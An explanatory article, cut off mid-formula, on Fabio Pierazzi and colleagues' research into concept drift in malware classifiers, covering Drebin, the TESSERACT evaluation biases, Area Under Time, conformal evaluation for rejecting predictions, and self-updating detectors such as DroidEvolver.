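# Fabio Pierazzi's research on concept drift in malware classifiers

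## How malware classifiers decay and how the decay is measured

A malware classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to tell malicious software from benign software (goodware). Its accuracy falls after deployment because software changes. Malware authors rewrite their programs to escape detection, new kinds of attack appear, and benign apps start using new operating system functions. Security researchers use the term concept drift for any change over time in the data a classifier receives that makes it less accurate.

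Fabio Pierazzi has worked on concept drift since the late 2010s with Lorenzo Cavallaro, Feargus Pendlebury and others. Pierazzi (2025) describes himself on his Bluesky profile as an associate professor in information security at University College London; an older King's College London staff page, *Fabio Pierazzi*, lists him as a lecturer at King's. The joint papers cover how to measure classifier decay, when to withhold a prediction, whether a classifier can update itself without human labels, and why the decay happens.

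### From an app to a label

*Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014) describes an Android malware detector of the same name that recurs throughout this research. The detector analyses an app without running it. It searches the manifest, the file in which every Android app declares what it needs, for the hardware and permissions the app requests, the names of its components and the system messages it listens for. It searches the disassembled code for calls to restricted system functions, the permissions those calls actually use, calls that often occur in malware, and network addresses. Each distinct item has its own position in a vector, which had about 545,000 positions in the original experiments. A position holds 1 if the app contains the item and 0 if it does not.

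A linear support vector machine then learns a weight $w_s$ for each feature $s$, by finding the flat boundary that separates the training malware from the training goodware with the widest margin. To classify a new app $x$, Drebin adds up the weights of the features the app contains:

$$f(x)=\sum_{s\in x} w_s$$

If the sum exceeds a threshold, the classifier labels the program as malware. A malware family is a group of malicious programs that share code or behaviour and have a common name. FakeInstaller, the largest family in the Drebin data, sends text messages to premium numbers. The five features that contribute most to its detection are two message-sending calls, the permission to send messages, the use of telephone hardware and the permission to read the phone's state. Together they add an average of 3.55 to the sum.

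The same arithmetic suggests how such a detector ages. For another family, GoldDream, one of the features with the highest weights is the address of a single server, at 0.93. If the attackers move to another server, new samples lose that 0.93, and nothing in the model replaces it until someone retrains the model.

Arp and colleagues tested Drebin on 123,453 benign apps and 5,560 malicious ones from 2010 to 2012. They split the apps at random ten times, each time using about two thirds for training and the rest for testing. Drebin detected 94% of the malware while wrongly flagging 1% of the benign apps. In another experiment, they removed a whole malware family from the training data, and Drebin had difficulty detecting that family. Putting ten samples back raised the average detection rate by more than 25 percent. This is reason to doubt the 94% figure, because a random split nearly always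 leaves relatives of the test malware in the training set.

### Precision, recall and F1

The drift papers mostly report three scores. Write TP for the malware apps a classifier flags, FN for those it misses, FP for the goodware it flags by mistake and TN for the goodware it correctly lets through. Precision is the share of flagged apps that really are malware, recall is the share of malware that the classifier flags, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

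$$P=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad R=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}=\frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN}$$

F1 does not count true negatives (TN), the goodware apps correctly labelled as goodware. Suppose 100 of 1,000 apps are malicious, and a classifier catches 80 of them with 20 false alarms. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.80, although the classifier labels 96% of the apps correctly. A useless classifier that calls everything goodware would still label 90% of the apps correctly, but its recall would be zero. F1 is useful when malware is rare because it leaves out the easy goodware, but this also makes the score sensitive to the proportion of malware in the test set.

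### Three kinds of shift

A trained classifier relies on future apps coming from the same joint distribution of features $x$ and labels $y$ as the training apps. *Transcending TRANSCEND* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020; published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2022) describes three ways this can fail.

Covariate shift is a change in $P(x)$, the frequency of the features, as when a system call that few apps used becomes common in malware. Label shift is a change in $P(y)$, as when malware becomes a larger share of all new apps. Concept drift in the strict sense is a change in $P(y\mid x)$, so that the same features come to imply a different label. Barbero and colleagues give the example of a new malware family that looks just like goodware in the features the classifier records. A feature vector that used to indicate goodware may now belong to either class, and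 the classifier will misclassify the new family even if neither $P(x)$ nor $P(y)$ has changed.

Security papers call all three kinds of shift "concept drift" because, in practice, it is extremely hard to tell how much of a classifier's error comes from each. A single event can also cause all three. For example, a wave of premium-message fraud would increase the share of malware, the frequency of message-sending calls, and the probability that an app with such calls is malicious. Barbero and colleagues also use the term in this broad sense.

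### How test design hid the decay

In the late 2010s, published studies reported F1 scores as high as 0.99 for malware classifiers, which gave little sign of a problem. In *TESSERACT*, presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2019, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) traced such scores to two flaws in the experiments and said their own earlier work was also affected.

They called the first flaw temporal bias. Ten-fold cross-validation, a common procedure, shuffles the data into ten parts, trains on nine, tests on the tenth and rotates. If the malware spans several years, the training set will probably include a member of every family, even families that nobody had seen when the test app came out. A detector in real use has to classify new families without having trained on any examples of them.

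The other flaw, spatial bias, concerns the proportion of malware. The classifier above has a recall of 80% and raises 20 false alarms among 900 goodware apps. Testing it on 900 malware and 100 goodware apps instead would leave very few goodware apps to misclassify, so precision would rise to nearly 1 and F1 from 0.80 to 0.89 without any improvement in the classifier.

Pendlebury and colleagues proposed three constraints on any test:

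1. Every training app must be older than every test app. (Earlier researchers had already asked for this one.)
2. Within each test period, malware and goodware must come from the same window of time. Otherwise a model may learn to tell old apps from new ones, for instance by system calls that did not exist when the malware was written.
3. The share of malware in the test data must be close to its share in the wild.

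They found estimates of malware's share of Android apps ranging from 6%, according to a company in the industry, to 18.8% in AndroZoo, a public archive of millions of dated apps. They settled on 10%, with individual months between 8% and 12%. In the extended *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) warn against treating 10% as a universal benchmark. The constraint applies only to the test data, so a developer may train on any mix of malware and benign apps that works.

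### Area Under Time

A test that obeys the constraints yields a score for each month. To compare detectors by a single number, Pendlebury and colleagues defined Area Under Time, or AUT:

$$\mathrm{AUT}=\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}f_1+f_2+\dots+f_{N-1}+\tfrac{1}{2}f_N}{N-1}$$

Here $N$ is the number of test periods and $f_k$ is the chosen score, usually F1, in period $k$. The formula averages the scores of each pair of neighbouring periods and then averages the results, so the first and last periods count half as much as the others. Monthly F1 scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 give pair averages of 0.8 and 0.6, and so an AUT of 0.7. A perfect detector would have an AUT of 1.

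AUT measures how well a classifier performs over a period, but not whether its performance rises or falls. Scores of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 give an AUT of 0.7, as do the same scores in reverse order or a constant score of 0.7. Kan and colleagues therefore added the option of computing AUT over shorter windows. AUT also depends on which years the tester picks. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) found this and other biases in datasets that obey all three constraints.

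### How far the detectors fell

Pendlebury and colleagues used 129,728 AndroZoo apps from 2014 to 2016. They trained classifiers on the first year and tested them on the other two without retraining. Kan and colleagues extended the data to 259,230 apps and four test years. Besides Drebin, the tests included MaMaDroid, which models the order in which an app calls system functions, and DeepDrebin, a neural network that takes Drebin's features as input. All the scores in the table come from data with about 10% malware.

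| Study | Detector | F1, ten-fold cross-validation | AUT of F1, training on 2014 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendlebury and colleagues, 24 test months | Drebin | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Pendlebury and colleagues, 24 test months | MaMaDroid | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Kan and colleagues, 48 test months | Drebin | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Kan and colleagues, 48 test months | DeepDrebin | 0.84 | 0.49 |

The order of merit changed too. MaMaDroid had the best published score of the detectors in the 2019 study, 0.99, and came last once the constraints applied. Its original test set was 86% malware. When Pendlebury and colleagues trained and tested it on 90% malware, it scored 0.96 even with the training data strictly older than the test data, so an unrealistic class mix can hide the decay completely. (With 90% malware, a program that flags every app gets an F1 of 0.95.)

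The evidence that the second constraint prevents inflated scores is weaker. In the 2019 study, drawing malware and goodware from different years raised Drebin's F1 from 0.58 in the realistic setting to 0.77. In the larger 2024 dataset, the same mistake lowered it from 0.47 to 0.30. Mismatched time windows make a score hard to interpret, but they do not consistently inflate it.

Most of the errors in the first two years were missed malware. Over the 24 test months in the 2019 study, Drebin missed 3,851 malicious apps and raised 965 false alarms, with an average precision of 0.75 and recall of 0.48. The misses were partly due to the share of malware in the training data. Raising it from 10% to 25% reduced them to 2,815, but increased false alarms to 2,156. AUT rose only slightly, from 0.58 to 0.62. MaMaDroid gained much more from the same kind of tuning. Its AUT rose from 0.32 to 0.53, still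 below the 0.58 of untuned Drebin.

Kan and colleagues' shorter windows show when performance fell. Drebin's AUT was 0.72 in the first test year, 0.51 in the second and 0.39 in both the third and the fourth. The 2019 study had found its deep-learning detector the most robust of the three, with an AUT of 0.64, but had warned against generalising from that. The advantage disappeared over the four years, as DeepDrebin did better than Drebin in the second year and slightly worse in the other three.

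McFadden, Kan and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of "TESSERACT"*, counted 415 citations of the critique by September 2024, but found only 27 citing papers that had removed both kinds of bias from their own tests. Ten had used AUT.

Malware classifiers still decay on newer apps. In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) assembled 858,859 Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015. A support vector machine on Drebin-style features had an average F1 of 0.90 with no time gap between training and test data, 0.44 with a short gap and 0.33 with a long one. The standard deviation at the short gap was 0.30, so the classifier must have done far better in some test years than in others.

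Two other papers from 2026 report detectors that decay much less, built from AI agents that reason about what an app does. *Moirae* (2026) describes one that needs no training on labelled apps. Its accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% on apps from 2017 to 2021, though its recall had fallen to about 77% by 2021. The multi-agent detector in *MARD* (2026) kept its F1 above 84% for five years. Both papers also report results for CL-Malware, a conventionally trained detector. Its accuracy on apps from 2021 was 61.5% in *Moirae* and 71.4% in *MARD*, so how much accuracy falls depends on the details of the test as well as on the detector. The agents' stability also calls for some caution, because if the general-purpose models behind them were trained on text written after 2021, that text may have included descriptions of the malware in the test. This would be another way for knowledge of the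 future to affect the results.

### Three responses to drift

The operator of an ageing classifier can reject its doubtful predictions without changing the model. When an app looks too unlike the training data, Transcend and its successor Transcendent quarantine it for an analyst to examine instead of labelling it. The drawback is the resulting queue of apps to review.

Updating the model requires labels. When Pendlebury and colleagues retrained Drebin every month on all the new apps with their true labels, its AUT rose from 0.58 to 0.82. That took 71,988 labels in two years, or about 99 a day, and they cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 apps a day. Variants that need fewer labels either ask experts to label a small selection of apps (active learning) or retrain the model on its own predictions.

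To find the cause of the decay, a designer works out which malware families or features the errors come from. The designer then knows whether the detector needs new training examples or a different way of describing apps, but still has to make the change.

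## How conformal evaluation decides which predictions to reject

Transcend and Transcendent decide which predictions to reject by comparing each new app with earlier apps that carry the predicted label. The statistics come from conformal prediction, a method for making predictions with a known error rate.

### Conformal prediction

A conformal predictor outputs a set of labels instead of a single one. The user picks an error rate $\varepsilon$, say 5%, and the set contains the true label with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. Shafer and Vovk (2007), in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, prove this for exchangeable examples, meaning that every ordering of the examples is equally likely. Exchangeability holds for independent draws from one fixed distribution but not for apps from a drifting stream, where new apps differ systematically from old ones.

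Barbero and colleagues list a second condition, that every new example belongs to a class already present in the training data. (Their paper misprints the guarantee as "no more than" $1-\varepsilon$, which would limit how often the set is right.)

To build the set, the predictor uses a nonconformity measure, a function that scores how different a new example is from a set of earlier ones. For each possible label, it adds the new example to the data under that label, scores every example, and calculates the share that score at least as high as the new one. This share is the label's p-value. A low p-value means that the example would be unusual if it had that label, so the predictor keeps only the labels whose p-values exceed $\varepsilon$.

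*Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning* (Gammerman and Vovk, 2008) gives the example of a patient with acute abdominal pain and nine possible diagnoses. Dyspepsia, the correct diagnosis, had a p-value of 80.56%, cholecystitis had 5.72%, and none of the others had more than 3%. With $\varepsilon$ at 10%, the prediction set contains only dyspepsia. At 5% it also includes cholecystitis, and at 1% it contains five diagnoses, so reducing errors makes the prediction less specific.

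Once $\varepsilon$ reaches the largest p-value, the prediction set is empty. An empty set is wrong if the example belongs to one of the known classes, so getting one at a low $\varepsilon$ suggests that the example is unlike the training data. Gammerman and Vovk call the largest p-value the prediction's credibility. The prediction's confidence is one minus the second-largest p-value.

A prediction can have high confidence but low credibility. In a test on handwritten digits, a conformal predictor mistook a 6 for a 4. Its confidence was 98.93%, because every digit other than 4 had a p-value of 1.07% or less. But its credibility was only 1.43%, which means the image did not look much like a 4 either. The confidence was high only because the other digits were even worse matches.

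### Checking another classifier's label

In *Transcend* (2017), Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues used these statistics to check labels that another classifier had already assigned, a procedure they call a conformal evaluator. (Pierazzi did not co-write this paper, but he co-wrote its 2022 successor.) The malware detector makes predictions as before, and the evaluator accepts or rejects each one.

The evaluator needs calibration examples, which are apps with known labels that serve for comparison. Let $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_n$ be the nonconformity scores of the calibration examples in class $y$, and let $\alpha^*$ be the score of the new app relative to that class. The p-value of the new app for class $y$ is

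$$p_y=\frac{|\{i:\alpha_i\ge\alpha^*\}|}{n}$$

If the classifier predicts the class $\hat y$, then

$$\text{credibility}=p_{\hat y},\qquad \text{confidence}=1-\max_{y\ne\hat y}p_y$$

Suppose the p-values are 0.32 for the predicted class and 0.08 for the other. Credibility is then 0.32 and confidence is 0.92. A conformal predictor would report the same two numbers, since it always predicts the class with the largest p-value. If the classifier chose the other class instead, the conformal predictor's numbers would stay the same, but the evaluator would report a credibility of 0.08 and a confidence of 0.68. Even a low threshold might then be enough to reject the prediction.

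Transcend sets a credibility threshold for each class and rejects any prediction whose credibility is below the threshold for the predicted class. An operator can also set confidence thresholds. High credibility with low confidence indicates that the app resembles more than one class, while low credibility with high confidence indicates that it resembles none of them.

Conformal evaluation uses p-values instead of the probabilities that many classifiers already attach to their labels, although rejecting labels with low probabilities would be simpler. Jordaney (2019), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Evolving Threats*, objects to using probabilities because they must add up to 1 across all classes. If an app belongs to neither of two classes, a low probability for one forces a high probability for the other, but both p-values can be low. When Jordaney left a Windows malware family called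 Tracur out of the training data, its samples had p-values close to zero for every known family, but some of their probabilities exceeded 0.5.

The method is not specific to malware. *FIRCE* (2026) applies conformal evaluation to network intrusion detection.

### A worked example

For a linear classifier such as Drebin, the nonconformity score can be the negated distance from the boundary, because the samples nearest the boundary are the least clear cases. A sample at distance 0.2 scores −0.2 and one at distance 2.0 scores −2.0, so the nearer sample has the higher score and counts as less typical of its class.

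Suppose ten goodware calibration examples lie on the benign side at distances of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0, and the threshold for goodware is 0.25.

- The classifier labels a new app as benign at distance 0.45. Two calibration examples, at 0.2 and 0.4, are at least as close to the boundary. The p-value is 2/10 = 0.2, so the evaluator rejects the prediction.
- The classifier labels another app as benign at distance 1.7. Eight calibration examples are at least as close to the boundary. The p-value is 0.8, and the evaluator accepts the prediction.

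Gammerman and Vovk's formula also counts the new example itself, so the first app would get a p-value of 3/11, or 0.27, and pass. The difference matters with so few calibration examples but is negligible with thousands.

A p-value of 0.8 for a sample classified as goodware means that 80% of the goodware used for calibration looked at least as odd as the sample, not that the label has an 80% chance of being right. Without drift, the p-values of ordinary goodware are spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, so even then a threshold of 0.25 rejects about a quarter of it, and a higher threshold rejects more.

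### Why low credibility should mean a wrong label

The 2017 paper showed that rejection could work but had no theory of why. Barbero and colleagues supplied an argument, which runs as follows:

1. If new samples are exchangeable with the training data and belong to known classes, very low credibility is rare.
2. A sample with very low credibility is therefore probably one for which these assumptions fail. In other words, it is drifting.
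3. The classifier relies on a similar assumption, that new samples come from the same distribution as the training data.
4. Its prediction for a drifting sample is therefore likely to be wrong, and the evaluator should reject it.

The first premise is Gammerman and Vovk's theorem that if all examples come independently from one distribution, credibility falls to $\varepsilon$ or below with probability at most $\varepsilon$.

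Barbero and colleagues suggest that the second step of conformal evaluation in effect treats low credibility as a high probability that the assumptions have failed. This step is weaker because a p-value gives the chance of a sample at least this odd if there is no drift. The chance of drift given an odd sample also depends on how common drift is. Suppose 10 of 1,000 new apps are drifting, and a threshold of 0.05 catches all of them. It will also reject about 50 of the 990 ordinary apps, so only about one in six rejected apps is drifting.

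The last step also has a gap, because the classifier can still label a drifting app correctly when the assumption fails, even though there is no longer reason to expect its usual accuracy. The method does not depend wholly on this argument, since its thresholds come from calibration examples with known labels. If low credibility did not go with wrong predictions in those examples, the calibration would show it.

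The argument also gives no reason to trust predictions with high credibility, only a reason to distrust those with low credibility. Suppose a new kind of malware lands on the benign side of the boundary in the worked example, at distance 1.7. Its p-value is 0.8, the same as a harmless app's would be in that position, so the evaluator accepts the benign prediction. This follows from the definitions, however well the classifier has performed in the past. Jordaney similarly notes that malware tends to get high p-values for the wrong class because attackers often design it to be indistinguishable from goodware.

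### The choice of nonconformity measure

In the worked example, the evaluator misses the new malware because its nonconformity measure depends only on distance from the boundary. For apps predicted benign, requiring a p-value of at least 0.25 rejects exactly those closer than 0.5 to the boundary. The p-value converts the distance to a scale from 0 to 1 but leaves the samples in the same order. For a single linear classifier with fixed calibration examples, you could get the same rejections by taking any probability that always increases with distance and setting a separate cut-off for each class.

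A drifting app can be far from the decision boundary. A linear classifier gives no weight to features that never occurred in training, so if an app contained a few familiar benign features and hundreds of unfamiliar ones, only the familiar ones would affect its distance from the boundary. The app would then lie as far from the boundary as typical goodware, but also far from all the goodware in the training set.

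Barbero and colleagues also describe measuring distance from the centre of the goodware class, which could give such an app a low p-value if the feature vector has positions for the unfamiliar features. No measure can distinguish malware from goodware with the same recorded features, because any function of those features gives both apps the same score.

Shafer and Vovk show that the guarantee of conformal prediction holds for every nonconformity measure, but that a poor measure produces large and uninformative label sets. The guarantee therefore doesn't help in choosing a measure, since even random scores would satisfy it. For conformal evaluation, Barbero and colleagues advise designers to worry less about the formula for distance than about what the distance is measured from. Rescaling the scores doesn't change the p-values, because these depend only on how the scores are ranked.

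Designers can test a measure before deployment with an alpha assessment, which plots the p-values of correct and incorrect predictions separately. If the two groups overlap heavily, no threshold will separate them. In Jordaney's analysis of Drebin on its original data, the groups were far enough apart to be useful. Correct predictions had an average credibility of about 0.5, as an even spread would produce, and incorrect ones averaged less than 0.2. But the p-values of malware for its own class were clustered at the low end, which Jordaney took as a sign that drift could cause trouble in that class.

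Changing the measure used to score predictions can reduce errors. *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts* (Yumlembam, Issac and Jacob, 2025) compares two scores, the output probability of a single model and the uncertainty of a group of neural networks. On a dataset consisting mainly of packed malware, in which the code is compressed or encrypted to hide it, the rate of wrongly accepted predictions was 22.8% with the single model's probability and 16% with the group's uncertainty. Some of the improvement may come from a new way of setting thresholds that the paper also introduces.

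### Four ways to calibrate

The calibration scores must come from a classifier that did not train on the examples it scores, or those examples will look too easy. Transcend's original solution, the transductive conformal evaluator (TCE), removes each training example in turn, retrains the classifier on the others and computes a p-value for the removed example.

TCE uses all the data, but it needs one training run per example. Jordaney's analysis of Drebin, with about 129,000 apps, took 18 days on a four-core desktop processor, even with a shortcut that produced all the scores for a p-value in one run. In the 2022 paper's experiments, training the classifier once took about ten minutes, and Barbero and colleagues estimated that the full procedure would take 1.9 CPU years. They introduced three evaluators that need less computation.

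| Evaluator | How it splits the training data | Main weakness | CPU time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCE | Leaves out one example at a time | One training run per example | 1.9 years (estimate) |
| Approximate TCE | Leaves out one of ten equal parts at a time | Assumes that leaving out a whole part barely moves the boundary | 46.1 hours |
| Inductive conformal evaluator (ICE) | Splits the data once, into a training part and a calibration part | Results depend on a single split | 11.5 hours |
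| Cross-conformal evaluator (CCE) | Uses each of ten equal parts in turn for calibration | Must store and run ten models | About 36 hours |

The approximate TCE pools the p-values from its ten rounds to set the thresholds, then trains one final classifier on all the data. This is sound if the decision boundary learned without a tenth of the examples is close to the one learned without any single example. Linear classifiers are fairly stable in this way. A less stable model would need the data split into more parts, which would increase the computation again. With as many parts as examples, the procedure becomes the original TCE.

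ICE trains only once and never computes p-values for the apps it trains on. It calibrates on a small share of the data, so it can perform better or worse than TCE depending on how the data is split.

CCE reduces this element of luck by running ten ICEs. It keeps all ten classifiers, each with its own calibration examples and thresholds. When a new app arrives, every classifier makes a prediction and checks it against its thresholds, and CCE accepts the result if more than half accept it. If the ten run in parallel, CCE takes no longer than ICE. After deployment, an operator can change the number of required votes without recalibrating. Requiring more votes leads to more rejections.

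Barbero and colleagues recommend ICE where computing power is scarce or the model changes often, for example daily, and CCE where the operator has enough computing power to run it. On a Windows dataset small enough for the original TCE, they found little difference between TCE and the evaluators that need less computation.

### Setting the thresholds

The remaining step is to choose the credibility threshold below which a prediction is rejected. A simple method is to take the p-values of the correctly classified calibration examples in each class and set that class's threshold at their first quartile, the value below which a quarter of them fall. But this method doesn't account for how many rejected apps the analysts can handle.

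Transcend's original procedure let the analyst fix either the share of accepted predictions that should be correct or the share of samples that the team could investigate. It then tried every pair of thresholds on a grid, one for goodware and one for malware, and chose the pair that did best on the other quantity. Barbero and colleagues restated this as constrained optimisation. In their main experiments, the problem was to find the thresholds $\tau_g$ for goodware and $\tau_m$ for malware that solve

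$$\max_{\tau_g,\tau_m}\;F_1(\text{accepted predictions})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\text{rejection rate}<15\%$$

Without a limit on the rejection rate, the search could reach a high F1 by accepting only a few very easy predictions. An operator with a small team can instead minimise the rejection rate while keeping F1 at 0.8 or above.

Grid search becomes impractical as the number of classes grows. With one threshold per class and 100 candidate values for each, two classes give 10,000 combinations, but eight malware families give $10^{16}$. Barbero and colleagues therefore try random combinations and keep the best one that satisfies the constraint. The search stops after a fixed number of draws or a long run of draws without improvement.

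To compare the two searches, they trained on one month of Android apps and tested on the other 59. Grid search tried 1,317,520 combinations, while random search was limited to 10,000. Both reached an F1 of 0.99 on the accepted predictions, against 0.95 with no rejection, but random search left 3,259 false positives and grid search left 2,187.

These F1 scores also seem to treat goodware as the positive class. The paper lists 19,486 false negatives and a recall of 0.92 when no predictions are rejected, but the dataset contains only 26,387 malicious apps, so recall would be at most 0.26 if malware were the positive class. If goodware is the positive class, the false positives are malware that the classifier labeled benign, and the thresholds from random search let through about 50% more of it than those from grid search.

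The thresholds satisfy the 15% limit only on the calibration data, which should contain little drift, whichever search finds them. As new apps become less like the old ones, more of them fall below the thresholds and the rejection rate can rise past the limit. Barbero and colleagues consider this desirable as long as most of the rejected predictions are wrong, and suggest retraining when the rejection rate rises.

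## How well rejection works, and how it compares with updating the model

### The Android test

Barbero and colleagues tested Transcendent on 232,848 benign and 26,387 malicious Android apps from AndroZoo, dated January 2014 to December 2018. They used the 2014 apps to train the Drebin classifier and calibrate Transcendent with the 15% limit on rejections, then tested on each of the next 48 months without retraining.

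This test replaced a flawed one. The 2017 Transcend paper had simulated drift by merging two collections of apps, Drebin and Marvin, which could differ for reasons unrelated to time, such as how each team gathered its apps. Barbero and colleagues compared the features of the training and test malware using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and has no upper limit. It was 696.66 in the 2017 data and averaged 189.55 in the new data. The drifting apps in the older test were therefore unusually easy to spot, though the two figures don't measure how much this inflated the results.

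The table gives the AUT of F1 over the 48 months. The last three columns count only the predictions that the evaluator accepted.

| Evaluator | No rejection | Credibility thresholds | Credibility and confidence thresholds | Probability thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate TCE | 0.480 | 0.829 | 0.822 | 0.531 |
| ICE | 0.440 | 0.762 | 0.887 | 0.388 |
| CCE | 0.483 | 0.950 | 0.962 | 0.532 |

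Credibility thresholds helped far more than thresholds on the classifier's own probabilities. Adding confidence made a clear difference only for ICE, perhaps because it made up for some of the information ICE loses by calibrating on a small share of the data.

With credibility thresholds, the approximate TCE and ICE kept F1 above 0.8 for two years, which Barbero and colleagues describe as doubling the model's lifespan. They also say that without rejection, the classifier becomes "worse than random" in under a year, but this seems too harsh. When 10% of apps are malicious, flipping a coin gives an F1 of about 0.17, while the classifier averaged well over 0.4 across four years.

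Rejections averaged 26.45 apps a day, well below the estimated labelling capacity of 80. But the dataset contains only about 142 apps per day, so the evaluators rejected nearly a fifth of them. *DRMD* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a detector that learns by trial and error, cites an upper estimate of 10,000 apps submitted to Google Play each day. At the same rejection rate, about 1,900 of those apps would need labelling each day. Barbero and colleagues found thresholds that kept ICE's rejection rate below 10% throughout, but F1 on the accepted predictions was lower.

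### Were the rejected predictions wrong?

For the approximate TCE and ICE, the rejected predictions had an F1 of 0 in every test month. This means only that they included no true positives. It doesn't show that the classifier would have got all of them wrong, as Barbero and colleagues take it to, because F1 ignores true negatives. If an evaluator rejects 100 apps that the classifier labelled as goodware, and 20 of them are malware, F1 is 0 even though 80 of the labels were right. An evaluator that rejected goodware labels at random would also get an F1 of 0.

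Judging by the paper's figures, many of the rejected predictions were probably correct. The evaluators rejected 26.45 apps a day, or about 38,600 over the four years. The dataset has only 26,387 malicious apps, including those from the training year, so at least 12,000 of the rejected apps were goodware. If every rejection had prevented a mistake, the classifier would have raised at least 12,000 false alarms without rejection. In the 2019 *TESSERACT* study, Drebin raised 965 false alarms in two years.

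Elsewhere in the paper, Barbero and colleagues make a narrower claim, that all the rejected malware would have evaded the classifier. This does follow from an F1 of 0, and it is still useful, because an analyst who worked through the queue would have found malware that the classifier had missed. The analyst would also have spent time on harmless apps. CCE's rejected predictions had an AUT of 0.064, so it also sent analysts some malware that the classifier had already caught.

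The high scores for accepted predictions need a similar qualification, because rejection removes missed malware from the score and leaves it for someone else to find. It doesn't help the classifier detect more malware.

### Other kinds of file and another way to reject

Barbero and colleagues also tried ICE on Windows programs and PDF files. The Windows data had 47,888 benign and 69,202 malicious programs from 2017. They trained the classifier, a set of decision trees, on the first five months. When a burst of drifting malware arrived in month six, Transcendent rejected more predictions. Probability thresholds performed poorly and tended to reject many correct predictions.

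The PDF data had 181,792 benign and 7,163 malicious files from five weeks in 2012, and showed little drift. Probability thresholds worked much better on this data than on Android. Transcendent still outperformed them, with an F1 of 1.0 on the predictions it accepted. Neither dataset is known to have a realistic mix of benign and malicious files, so the comparison between methods is more informative than the scores.

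A rival method, CP-Reject, uses conformal prediction to decide what to reject. For each batch of apps, it accepts as many predictions as it can while keeping the expected number of errors below a limit. On the Android data, its accepted and rejected predictions had similar F1 scores, so it was not separating good predictions from bad ones. Barbero and colleagues attribute this to its reliance on exchangeability, and it did do much better on the PDF files. The Android comparison does not fully isolate the rejection method, though, because CP-Reject used a random forest and a different nonconformity measure.

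None of these tests included an attacker trying to fool the evaluator. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, found that attacks designed for malware classifiers work differently against drift detectors.

### Updating on the classifier's own labels

Rejection leaves the ageing model as it was. Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *DroidEvolver*, proposed an Android detector that updates itself without human labels. It combines five linear models and handles each new app as follows:

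1. Each model scores the app and compares the score with those of earlier apps of the same class, which the system keeps in a small buffer. The result is much like a credibility p-value.
2. If a model's result falls outside a calibrated range, the system treats the app as drifting for that model and ignores the model's vote.
3. The weighted vote of the other models decides the label.
4. The system uses this label as a pseudo-label, meaning that it treats its own prediction as the truth and updates on the drifting app accordingly.

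The last step can reinforce the system's own mistakes. Suppose the models that still vote classify the first sample of a new spyware family as benign. The system labels the sample as goodware and adjusts its weights so that the sample's features count as more benign than before. The next sample of the family then scores as even more benign. The system gets no outside information that could correct the mistake.

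In the original test, DroidEvolver started from 6,286 apps dated 2011 and classified 57,539 newer ones. Its F1 was 95.27% and fell by only 1.06% a year on average over five years. But 51% of the apps in the dataset were malicious, and that proportion affects the accuracy of the pseudo-labels as well as the score. If a detector catches 95% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of goodware, one in twenty of its malware labels is wrong on a balanced dataset, but about a third are wrong when only 10% of apps are malicious. A system that learns from those labels would then get much worse training data from the same detector.

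*Investigating Labelless Drift Adaptation for Malware Detection* (Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2021), which Pierazzi co-wrote, evaluated DroidEvolver under realistic class ratios. According to *ADAPT* (2025), DroidEvolver's performance collapsed. *ActDroid* (2024) cites the study as showing that the system can poison itself. Kan and colleagues built a revised version, DroidEvolver++, which changed how the system produces and learns from pseudo-labels. It performed better than the original but still decayed quickly when it learned only from pseudo-labels.

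Other tests also found scores far below the original 95%. In *Fast & Furious* (2022), DroidEvolver had an F1 of about 67% on the Drebin data and 66% on a set of AndroZoo apps. Its accuracy on the Drebin data was 97%, even though it missed 41% of the malware. When Barbero and colleagues ran it on the first 24 test months of their own data, detection was mediocre but fairly stable until the last four months, when bad pseudo-labels made it worse. In every month, its drift check rejected more correct predictions than it kept. They suspect that the small buffer did not represent the full range of apps.

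### Newer attempts to do without labels

Despite DroidEvolver's failure, other methods may make better use of unlabelled apps. *ADAPT* introduces a pseudo-labelling method that works with neural networks and decision trees. On five datasets of Android, Windows and PDF files, it consistently outperformed the baseline models and competing methods.

In *LFreeDA*, a paper on Windows malware, Li and Bertino (2025) address a different weakness. In ordinary self-training, an older model labels the new samples without having learned from them, and only the next model trains on them. They argue that this wastes information, and that the unlabelled samples should also help train the model that assigns the pseudo-labels.

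These results are compatible with the 2021 finding, because a method can beat its competitors and still decay. How fast it decays depends on how good its pseudo-labels are. Every method of this kind also has an unavoidable limit, because unlabelled apps can reveal covariate shift but provide no direct evidence that the same features now imply a different label.

### Learning when to reject

Transcendent adds rejection to an already trained classifier. DRMD, which Pierazzi also co-wrote, trains one neural network to both classify and reject, using reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns from numerical rewards. For each app, the agent can label it goodware, label it malware or reject it.

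Each decision is a complete episode, unconnected to the next app. An earlier formulation combined many apps into one episode, as if the label given to one app affected which app came next. McFadden and colleagues compared the two using the same network, and the one-step version did better in 74 of 100 settings, by an average of 2.31 AUT points on a scale of 0 to 100.

The reward for labelling an app is

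$$R_{\text{label}}=\tfrac12\max(1,t)\cdot w\cdot r$$

Here $r$ is +1 for a correct label and −1 for a wrong one. The weight $w$ is 1 for goodware and about 10 for malware, to make up for malware being only a tenth of the data. The variable $t$ is the number of months since the first training app, so newer apps count for more.

The reward for rejecting depends on $R_L$, the reward that the agent's likelier label would have earned, and on a fixed cost $c$:

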